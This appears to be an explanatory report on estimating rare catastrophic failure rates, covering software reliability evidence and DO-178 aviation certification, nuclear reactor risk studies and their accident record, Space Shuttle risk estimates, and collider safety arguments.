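Engineers have some grounds for assuming that redundant computers' hardware fails independently, because they can put the computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies. They have no comparable way to separate the reasoning of two programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from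 the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have filtered out the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

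Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together on fewer than one input, on average, but they did so on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Others checked for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which three points lie on a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification. This fits the explanation that some inputs are harder than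 others for everyone.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. But the most experienced real-time programmer also made mistakes that others had made. According to Butler and Finelli, later experiments by other researchers confirmed the result. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might improve reliability by less than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless. It is also less risky where disagreement between the programs can trigger a safe response. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the flaps and slats. If their outputs differed for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. This arrangement misses only cases where both programs make the same mistake.

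These experiments could refute independence because the programs failed often enough for researchers to see joint failures. Butler and Finelli point out that no similar experiment could confirm independence for software that fails once in a billion hours, since researchers would see no joint failures whether or not the assumption was true. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models write code so cheaply. Cheaper versions don't solve the problem Butler and Finelli describe, and versions written by a single model might share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

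### Adding up weak evidence

A manufacturer usually relies on several kinds of evidence, which may include a test record, a good development method, experienced staff and some redundancy. Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that even together these fall far short of justifying a very low failure rate. Testing contributes little, since a failure-free run by itself gives only an even chance of another run as long. Most of the support would therefore have to come from the other evidence.

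Suppose a company's method has met an extreme target ten times out of ten. There is still a one-in-twelve chance, or 8.33%, that the eleventh program falls short. Testers now run this program for 1,000 hours without a failure. If a substandard program would fail once in 100,000 hours, it would pass this test 99% of the time, so passing lowers the chance that the program is substandard only to 8.26%. The assessor is slightly more confident, but far less confident than a limit of one in a billion requires.

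Even this example is generous, because it assumes the company knows its ten earlier programs met the target. In practice it could know this only after those programs had run for billions of hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought that better ways of combining evidence could slightly raise the levels that assessors can justify, but that the main obstacle was a shortage of evidence, which better statistics would not fix.

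### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators accepted this conclusion and chose a different kind of requirement. The main document is DO-178, a set of guidelines from RTCA, an American aviation standards body. According to a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, RTCA looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors but found no method it could trust enough, so DO-178 sets none.

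The FAA's 2024 circular explains the alternative, development assurance. Engineers can't find mistakes in a complex system by testing every state, as they can in a simple one, so the manufacturer must follow a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The process becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe.

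DO-178 has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) lists 66 objectives for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D in DO-178B, the 1992 version. The objectives cover matters such as plans, reviews, tests, and records that trace each piece of code to a requirement. For some objectives, people independent of the development team must do the work.

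None of the objectives is a failure rate. Between levels B and A, the tolerable rate for the corresponding failure conditions falls from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, while the list grows by one objective and more of the checking has to be independent. The extra objective is a test criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. If a program deploys a brake when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Engineers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so a gap can mean that there are too few tests, that a requirement is vague, or that the program contains code no requirement calls for.

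The current version, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. It keeps this approach but does mention statistical evidence. According to the contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), software reliability models, service history and exhaustive input testing come under "Alternative Methods". A developer who proposes an alternative has to show that it serves the same purpose as the objective it replaces. Rushby says this is difficult because DO-178 seldom states that purpose.

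Formal methods have their own supplement, DO-333. Under the older guidelines, developers who proved something about their code often had to run the usual tests anyway, because the text used the word "test". DO-333 lets them count formal analysis towards many objectives they would otherwise meet by review and some they would otherwise meet by testing, such as checking that a small unit of code meets its detailed requirements. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs for the A380. Developers still have to run tests on the actual flight computer, because a proof about code doesn't cover the hardware that runs it.

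The two main conditions are that the formal model represents the software conservatively and that the method of analysis is sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but can't miss the kind of error it is designed to detect. The developer gets credit for meeting an objective and never has to convert the proof into a probability.

### Whether a process implies a rate

Littlewood and Strigini objected to this arrangement. They argued that regulators evidently still need the software to have a very low failure probability but, because nobody can demonstrate one, accept good practice that doesn't demonstrate it either. Exempting software seemed unreasonable to them when the rest of the aircraft has to meet numerical limits. If the limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from an analysis of how much risk the aircraft can carry, it ought to cover failures from every cause, including design mistakes.

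The best defence of DO-178 is its record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to a software error. Software had also prevented many crashes, mainly by warning pilots who were about to fly into the ground. If the record showed that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, the process would be good evidence for that rate, whatever the theoretical objections.

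Rushby doubted that it did. Software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several lesser incidents, and the programs involved had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He put the overall failure rate of recent flight software at roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. That figure counts against the idea that programs that pass level A hardly ever fail, though it isn't directly comparable with the limit for catastrophic failures, because most of the failures it includes were not catastrophic.

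The causes of the failures are more informative than the rate. Rushby reported that essentially all of them came from flawed requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178 therefore seems to be very good at ensuring that code matches its requirements and much less good at ensuring that the requirements are right. The later 737 MAX crashes followed the same pattern, since MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as its specification required. They break the clean record that Rushby described only if "software error" includes a wrong specification. The distinction doesn't matter for passengers' safety, and any failure rate used in a safety case would have to count both programming errors and wrong specifications.

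It is also hard to say how much of the good record is due to DO-178, because nearly all airliner software has gone through some version of it, leaving no comparison group. Rushby mentioned other likely causes, including the long experience of the companies involved, close supervision by aircraft manufacturers and huge amounts of testing on complete aircraft. He worried that outsourcing was weakening some of them. Holloway and Johnson wrote in *Reducing Our Ignorance* (2011) that for any software safety standard, some respected experts would say that meeting it justifies no confidence at all, while others would say that it establishes safety beyond reasonable doubt. They called for retrospective studies of how well standards had worked, but noted that companies have legal and business reasons to keep the details secret.

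Rushby links process to failure rate by treating each higher level as raising the probability that a program has no faults at all. This explains why higher levels have more objectives, but someone still has to estimate the probability, and he accepted that nobody knew exactly how well DO-178 worked or why. Compliance is therefore good evidence that a program has fewer mistakes than it would otherwise have had. It is almost worthless as evidence for a figure such as 10⁻⁹ without the service record, which is available only after passengers have flown.

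### Software that can have a number

Leaving software out of the calculation can lead engineers to improve the wrong part of a system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Analysts commonly assign the program an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, so C appears to cause almost all the risk and engineers work on improving it. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and backup together fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, and the engineers should have worked on them instead. An estimate right to within a factor of ten would be enough to prevent this mistake.

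Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, also showed that some useful programs are small enough to test completely. His team's test system checked 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on/off flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core machine could check in less than four hours. Because every input would be tested, the result wouldn't depend on sampling or an assumed operating distribution, and it would resemble a proof more than an estimate. But the method soon becomes impractical as inputs grow. The same machine would need more than 50 million years to test a program that takes two 32-bit numbers.

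For programs with too many inputs, Ashmore recommends statistical testing. About 4.6 million successful tests support a failure probability of one in a million per demand with 99% confidence, if the tests match real use, the test computer behaves like the real one and an automatic checker can recognise wrong answers. The tests can't reveal wrong requirements. For software that runs continuously, the same calculation requires 4.6 million hours of testing to support a failure rate of only 10⁻⁶ per hour. Ashmore considers that much testing barely plausible.

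In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) think that demonstrating the reliability of critical software should be routine, though they knew of very few cases in which anyone had done it adequately. They set strict conditions, including matching inputs, perfect detection of failures, no hidden influences, and trials that are unaffected by anything left in memory from earlier runs.

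Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate this with a customer who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. They conclude that the customer can't simply put those hours into the formula, even though it requires only 46 million failure-free hours to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour at 99% confidence. An operating system's state depends on what has happened since it started, so a single trial is everything from start-up to shutdown. The trial's input is the whole timed sequence of events in between, which will almost certainly never occur again. Linux doesn't even start from the same state each time, because it leaves part of its memory uncleared to help generate random numbers.

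A reactor's protection software can satisfy the conditions much more easily. It watches the plant for a short period, shuts the reactor down if necessary, and then returns to a fixed starting state. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for slow systems like this. If software has to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure at their target falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days. They warned that tests of slow systems usually take much longer than that, and that checking each answer adds more time.

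The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Flight-control software runs for hours, carries information from one moment to the next and reads its sensors many times a second, so it fails most of the conditions for a statistical claim. A simple monitor that watches the flight controls and steps in when they go wrong might meet those conditions. Ashmore suggests testing such a monitor on every input that should make it act, if there are only a few million of them. The safety case would then have to deal separately with the monitor stepping in when nothing is wrong.

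## Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle: estimates compared with later accidents

Engineers made less extreme predictions for nuclear reactors and NASA's Space Shuttle than for airliners, and both have since operated long enough to roughly test those predictions.

### Calculating the chance of a core melt

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator in 1975 and published the results later that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

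The accident that mattered most was a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and may release large amounts of radioactivity. American commercial reactors of the kind in the study had run for a combined total of about 200 years without one. With 95% confidence, that record ruled out only rates above about 1.5% per reactor per year, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the probability instead.

Engineers had drawn fault trees for reactors before. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they used the results only to compare versions of a design, because they had little data and could not rule out unforeseen mishaps. Some officials wanted to go further and use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

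Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward in time depending on whether each safety system works. Fault trees, like those used for airliners, give the probability that each system fails. The team multiplied the probabilities along each path that ended in a core melt, then added the results.

One path began with the loss of power from the grid. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, because its radioactive products continue to decay, and something has to carry that heat away. At the plant in question, the team expected to lose grid power 0.2 times a year. The back-up cooling system would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and in a fifth of cases the grid would not return within about an hour, which was too late to use the normal system instead:

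0.2 × (1.5 × 10⁻⁴) × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

The team's multiplication took account of how losing grid power would affect the back-up cooling. They put the cooling's failure probability at 4 × 10⁻⁵ with grid power and nearly four times higher without it, because some of the pumps then relied on diesel generators, one of which the plant shared with the reactor next door. The analysts could allow for dependencies like this if they knew about them.

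Adding the probabilities of all the paths gave a core-melt probability of about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The team estimated that this figure could be off by a factor of five in either direction, giving a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, the estimate implied about a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year.

The team also checked its prediction against experience. Commercial and military power reactors had together run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which suggested a rate below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. The prediction was only 20 times lower than that. At the usual 95% confidence level, however, 2,000 accident-free reactor-years support an upper limit of about one in 670, so the prediction was about 30 times lower. This is still a small extrapolation compared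 with those for flight software.

Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. It estimated that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a nuclear accident. It also estimated that, with 100 reactors operating, an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor striking an American population centre.

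### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study, and Congressman Morris Udall told the NRC he had misgivings, particularly about the summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member panel, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

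Some of the study's assumptions made reactors look too safe. It had little data on many components, and the panel thought its treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate. Other assumptions probably made reactors look too dangerous. For example, the study gave operators little credit for improvising, although workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had kept the fuel cool in 1975 after a cable fire disabled much of their equipment.

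The panel's most striking example concerned control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. Experience suggested about 10⁻⁴ for a single rod. If the rods failed independently, the probability for all three would be 10⁻¹². As a pessimistic alternative, the analysts assumed that in 1% of the cases when one rod failed, all three would, which gives 10⁻⁶. They then took the geometric mean of the two:

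√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average of the same two numbers would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher, and the data gave no reason to prefer one kind of average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They much preferred a later estimate by NRC staff, based on a test that had found the shutdown system of a German reactor out of order. This was the only such failure in 659 reactor-years of experience with similar plants. The panel calculated from this that such systems fail four to five times as often as Rasmussen's team had estimated.

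The study also examined only two reactors in detail, one of each main American design, and applied the results to 98 others. At one of the two, an automatic pump switch cut the calculated risk of one type of accident tenfold, but many reactors of the same design lacked that switch.

The panel nevertheless judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, above all to find out which accidents mattered most. It had already helped with this at one plant, where two valves separated high-pressure cooling water from pipes that could not withstand the pressure. If the first valve failed, nobody would notice. According to the study, testing the valves every month would make their joint failure about 20 times less likely. By the time of the review, the plants with this weakness had dealt with it.

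One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented on the central question. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established. Some of his colleagues admitted to a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's findings. The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. The NRC still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but they could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

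Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to the study's conclusion that interruptions to normal operation, small losses of coolant and human error contributed heavily to risk. The accident combined all three. It provided little evidence about whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was correct, but it supported the panel's view that the study was more reliable for ranking dangers than for estimating their probabilities.

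Others thought the panel had been too harsh. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, Science Applications, Inc. agreed that the error range was much too narrow, but concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. A 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400*, compared the study's prediction with the operating record and concluded that the prediction could not be an underestimate.

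### Counting the accidents

The world's power reactors had accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years by the end of 2024. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, that should have produced about one. The actual number depends on what counts:

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years (approximate) | Observed rate | Compared with the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the United States since commercial light-water reactors became common | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times higher |
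| Major accidents worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 3 times higher |
| Reactors that melted in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times higher |
| The same, plus four earlier or smaller cases of melted fuel | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 9 times higher |

The last row adds Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, and the French reactors Saint-Laurent A1 in 1969 and A2 in 1980. None of the four was a light-water reactor, the type in Rasmussen's study, and in some of them only a small part of the fuel melted. Chernobyl's design was also very different from those in the study, but Fukushima's reactors were similar to them. Two of the three that melted there belonged to the same General Electric model line as Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the two plants Rasmussen's team examined.

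The strength of the evidence against the predicted meltdown rate depends heavily on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. If all five reactors had melted independently, the chance of seeing that many meltdowns at the predicted rate would be about 0.4%, which would be strong evidence against the prediction. But one tsunami caused three of the meltdowns, and the chance of three or more separate accidents is about 8%, which is much weaker evidence. A 95% confidence interval based on three accidents runs from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300 per reactor-year, which includes the original estimate. For someone living near a plant with several reactors, the number that melt also matters, because each one can release radioactivity.

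The observed rate of core melts also depends on the date of the count. By the day before the Fukushima accident, two cores had melted in about 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 7,200. A few days later the total was five, or one per 2,900. No core has melted in the roughly 5,500 reactor-years since, but that period alone gives a 95% upper confidence limit of only about one melt per 1,800 reactor-years.

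Near misses can provide more data because they are more common than meltdowns, but someone has to judge how close each one came to being an accident. In a 1982 study for the NRC, engineers Joseph Minarick and Charles Kukielka estimated how close each American incident from 1969 to 1979 had come to severe core damage. They calculated a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of such damage per 1,000 reactor-years, dozens of times higher than Rasmussen's estimate. The nuclear industry's review of the same incidents produced a much lower rate.

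By most counts, the 1975 figure was too low by a factor of three to five, although chance could explain much of the gap. The record is therefore near the top of the study's error range or within it. That is quite good for a prediction about rare accidents, and much better than von Hippel's doubts might have suggested. But the claim that the study could not have underestimated the risk looks wrong, or at least badly overconfident, given the worldwide accident record. The study's most serious failure was in its treatment of the sea.

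### Flooding at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the grid connection to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high swept over the sea defences, which the operator, TEPCO, had designed for a wave of 5.7 metres. Water flooded the buildings that housed most of the generators, the electrical switchgear and many of the batteries. The three reactors' cores melted over the next few days.

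A flood like this changes all the factors in the loss-of-power calculation above at once. Grid power is lost, back-up power almost certainly fails, and the operators almost certainly can't restore power in time. The product of these factors is therefore close to the frequency of the flood. If such a wave reached the site once in 1,000 years, it would contribute 10⁻³ per year, which is more than 160 times the figure for the whole loss-of-power path and 20 times the study's total for all causes.

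Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. It used air instead of seawater for cooling and stood on higher ground. Operators used it to keep the fuel cool in two other reactors. Its different design and location protected the plant better than a copy of the other generators would have.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered floods in its 1975 study, but did not calculate how often they would melt a core. For plants on rivers, the team relied on the practice of designing for a "probable maximum flood". At a site on the upper Mississippi, engineers calculated this flood by assuming that the heaviest snow in a century would melt as fast as the temperature could allow, then adding the largest rainstorm they thought possible. The resulting flow was nearly eight times the highest on record. For plants by the sea, the team noted that designers had to allow for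 the largest waves that could be expected, and judged the risk negligible.

That conclusion was reliable only if the largest wave had been chosen correctly. At Fukushima, TEPCO had evidence that its choice was wrong. A tsunami in 869 had flooded far inland along the same stretch of coast, and in 2008 the company's own engineers calculated that waves could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked for more research and left the sea wall as it was.

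Defenders of probabilistic studies can fairly reply that nobody had done a proper one for Fukushima. Japanese regulators had not required a full analysis of tsunami risk, and an honest one might have revealed that a single event could disable everything. The Lewis panel had also warned in 1978 that it was not convinced by the Reactor Safety Study's dismissal of fires and earthquakes. Still, the accident shows that a calculated core-melt frequency means little if it leaves out an external hazard. A formal proof would have had the same gap. Engineers could have proved that the shutdown logic always worked, and the reactors did shut down that afternoon, but the height of the sea would have been an assumption of the proof or missing from it.

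### Newer studies

Nuclear engineers now have far better studies than Rasmussen's from 1975. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a draft update that covered five plants separately, and then commissioned a peer review of it. The NRC also asked every American plant to look for its own weaknesses, so analysts no longer had to extend results from two reactors to all the others. Since 1988 it has required plants to show that they can cope for a time with a complete loss of alternating-current power, a danger that Rasmussen's study had highlighted.

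Designers can also use a study before a plant is built. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety documentation for a new British reactor, reports that the company used such calculations during design to balance the plant's systems. This is worthwhile even if the totals are wrong. In the valve problem of the 1970s, for example, the conclusion that monthly tests would make a failure 20 times less likely depends much less on a valve's exact failure rate than the core-melt total does.

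If engineers keep finding and correcting weaknesses, the historical accident rate should overstate the present risk. Operators changed their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and many plants bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. But the record is too short to measure the improvement. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the American benchmark for core damage as one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and the French one as ten times stricter. Operators would need 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident to confirm even the American figure with 95% confidence. The roughly 94 reactors in the United States would take about 320 years to accumulate that many, and the plants would change a great deal in that time.

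The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects that the studies assume plants comply with safety requirements and have no design mistakes, although inspectors report more than a thousand violations each year and operators report hundreds of design mistakes. It says the studies also assume that ageing does no damage and that the steel vessel around the core cannot fail. The 1975 study did include vessel failure, but gave it a probability of one in ten million per year, which has nearly the same effect on the total as leaving it out. The other omissions are more serious because a shared design mistake or a poor maintenance programme, like a flood, can weaken several systems at once.

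The Nuclear Regulatory Commission combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement and lets neither decide alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found similar combinations in all five industries it compared, including aviation and finance. Regulators set fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable and use probabilities to help with the remaining risks.

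### The British claim limit and Sizewell B

British regulators also guard against doubtful low estimates by setting a claim limit, the lowest failure probability they will accept for a kind of system, whatever the developer calculates. For a single computer-based protection system, the usual limit is one failure in 10,000 demands (10⁻⁴). A demand is an occasion when the system has to act, such as a sudden loss of coolant.

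The best-known case is Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast that began supplying electricity in 1995. Its primary protection system monitors the plant and shuts the reactor down if conditions become dangerous. The system was the first in a British power station to depend heavily on software, with around 100,000 lines of code. It has four separate channels, so a broken sensor or processor in one does not disable it. But all four run essentially the same software, so multiplying their failure probabilities could not justify a very low figure in the safety case.

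Testing could not justify a much lower figure either. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand with 99% confidence, a protection system has to pass about 46,000 realistic simulations of a plant emergency without a failure. Supporting 10⁻⁶ would take a hundred times as many. Service experience accumulates far too slowly. If a reactor needed its protection system once a year, confirming 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence would take 30,000 years without a failure.

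Independent analysts also used a mathematical analysis tool called MALPAS to compare the software with its specification, and others checked that the machine code matched the source code. These checks came closer to a formal proof than those done on most industrial software of the time. They gave the regulator more reason to accept the estimate of 10⁻⁴, but did not justify a lower one, because there was no agreed way to convert the analysis into a probability and the specification could still be wrong.

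The limit had a direct effect on the design. Suppose that a certain fault occurs once a year, and that the plant may fail to respond to it at most once in ten million years. A system with a claim of 10⁻⁴ leaves an unprotected fault once in 10,000 years, which is 1,000 times too often. For a fault that occurs only once in 1,000 years, the same system is just sufficient:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per year.

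Sizewell B therefore has a secondary protection system for the more frequent faults. It uses magnetic logic circuits and contains no software, so a programming mistake in the primary system cannot also disable it. The safety case still needs an argument that the two systems don't share some other weakness, such as a misunderstanding about how an accident would develop. But independence is much more believable here than for two programs written from the same specification. The anti-missile experiment showed that such programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

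The policy has affected later reactors too. In 2009 British regulators objected that the proposed design for what became Hinkley Point C relied too heavily on two computer-based systems. The companies added a back-up that uses no computers.

A claim limit leaves room for mistakes that the developer's calculation does not include, and obliges the developer to seek additional safety from a different source. At Fukushima, the air-cooled generator on higher ground provided this kind of additional safety. The regulator can apply the limit without believing that the software fails once in 10,000 demands. However, the limit is a round number based on judgement, and a very simple program may get no more credit than a complicated one. A developer who has reached the limit also gains nothing from further evidence.

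### The Space Shuttle

According to a 1989 article in *IEEE Spectrum* by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, NASA had turned against numerical risk assessment during the Apollo programme, after a contractor calculated a less than 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely. For the Shuttle, the agency relied mainly on lists of critical parts and on engineers' reviews of how each might fail, and officials had little to support a probability when they needed one.

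The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters after rubber O-rings failed to seal it in cold weather. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report, he compared the estimates that people at NASA had given him for the chance of losing a Shuttle on any flight, which ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from management.

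Feynman pointed out that if the chance of failure were one in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He looked for the basis of the figure and found almost none. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. The officer accepted that newer rockets chosen with special care might achieve one in 100. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success had to be very close to one. They were in effect using the need for a reliable Shuttle as evidence that it was reliable.

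The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, Feynman reported failure estimates of one in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer and one in 300 from NASA engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center. An independent consultant thought one or two failures per 100 flights was reasonable. Management again said one in 100,000. These people all knew the machine well, so expert judgement was clearly not precise, but most of the experts were still much closer to the truth than the managers.

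Inspectors had found after earlier flights that hot gas had eroded the O-rings. In one case the erosion had gone a third of the way through, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. If a bridge's beams crack a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because something is happening that its engineers don't understand. Each successful flight with damaged rings made the next flight seem more acceptable, although the rings had not improved.

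NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had made a hole in its wing during launch, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. All seven astronauts died. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it mainly as a maintenance problem.

The Shuttles flew 135 times before retiring in 2011, and two were lost, a rate of one in 68 flights. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of one in 100, it would have been 39%. The record therefore rules out management's estimate and fits the engineers', though with only two losses it also fits any rate from about one in 560 to one in 19.

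The risk behind that average changed greatly over time. Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts used what they had learned to estimate the risk of earlier flights. They put it at about one in 12 for the first flight in 1981, roughly one in 10 when *Challenger* launched, and about one in 90 for the last flights. By these estimates, even the pessimistic engineers of 1986 had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. The estimates may be somewhat too high, since at one in 10, two or three losses would be expected in the first 25 flights, and there was one. The analysts also had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew about the seals and the foam.

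After *Challenger*, NASA began commissioning proper probabilistic studies. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck examined the heat-resistant tiles on the Shuttle's underside. They estimated that tile failure would destroy a Shuttle about once in 1,000 flights, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of this risk. They also identified falling insulation as an important cause of damage, and recommended that NASA give priority to the most critical tiles and to reducing the debris. Like the 1975 reactor study, their study was most useful for showing where to look for weaknesses. The foam that destroyed *Columbia* hit a panel on the front edge of the wing, which the study did not cover.

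A formal proof of the Shuttle's flight software would have done little to prevent either accident, because the software caused neither. It was among the most carefully checked parts of the vehicle, and Feynman praised its testers for treating every error found late in testing as a serious failure of their process. Both accidents began with kinds of physical damage that NASA had seen on earlier flights and that its managers had accepted.

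## Particle colliders: a risk estimate that can never be tested

The accident records of reactors and the Space Shuttle eventually provided a rough check on their risk estimates. No such check is possible for a machine whose failure would destroy the Earth, because nobody would be left to record it. In 1999, newspapers and magazine readers began asking whether a new particle collider might do this, and physicists had to argue that the chance was negligible.

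A collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, began colliding protons in 2009. People feared that a collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or shift empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

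The RHIC fear that received most attention was that the collider would produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two ordinary kinds. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists what a disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable, lumps of it would have to carry a negative charge, and RHIC would have to produce one. The lump would then have to survive as ordinary matter slowed it down, and keep absorbing nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, accepts that most experts find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

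### Cosmic rays as a test record

The main safety argument relies on evidence from cosmic rays as well as on those theories. These particles from space have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years, some with more energy than any collider can produce. According to CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), each of the LHC's two largest detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions over its planned life, while more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has undergone the equivalent of about a billion complete LHC programmes.

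The rule for runs without failures turns this record into an upper confidence bound. A billion programmes without a disaster would support, with 95% confidence, a probability of disaster below 3 × 10⁻⁹ in one more programme. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimates that the Earth's own record contains about 600,000 times as many collisions as ten years at the LHC, which would support a bound of only 5 × 10⁻⁶. Including other stars makes the record much longer, since our galaxy alone has more than 100 billion.

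Like software tests, cosmic-ray collisions count as evidence only if they match real use, and they don't match it exactly. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so anything dangerous it created would keep moving at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. A collider's beams meet head-on, so they could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. Physicists therefore looked for places in nature where a dangerous object would start out slow or come to a stop.

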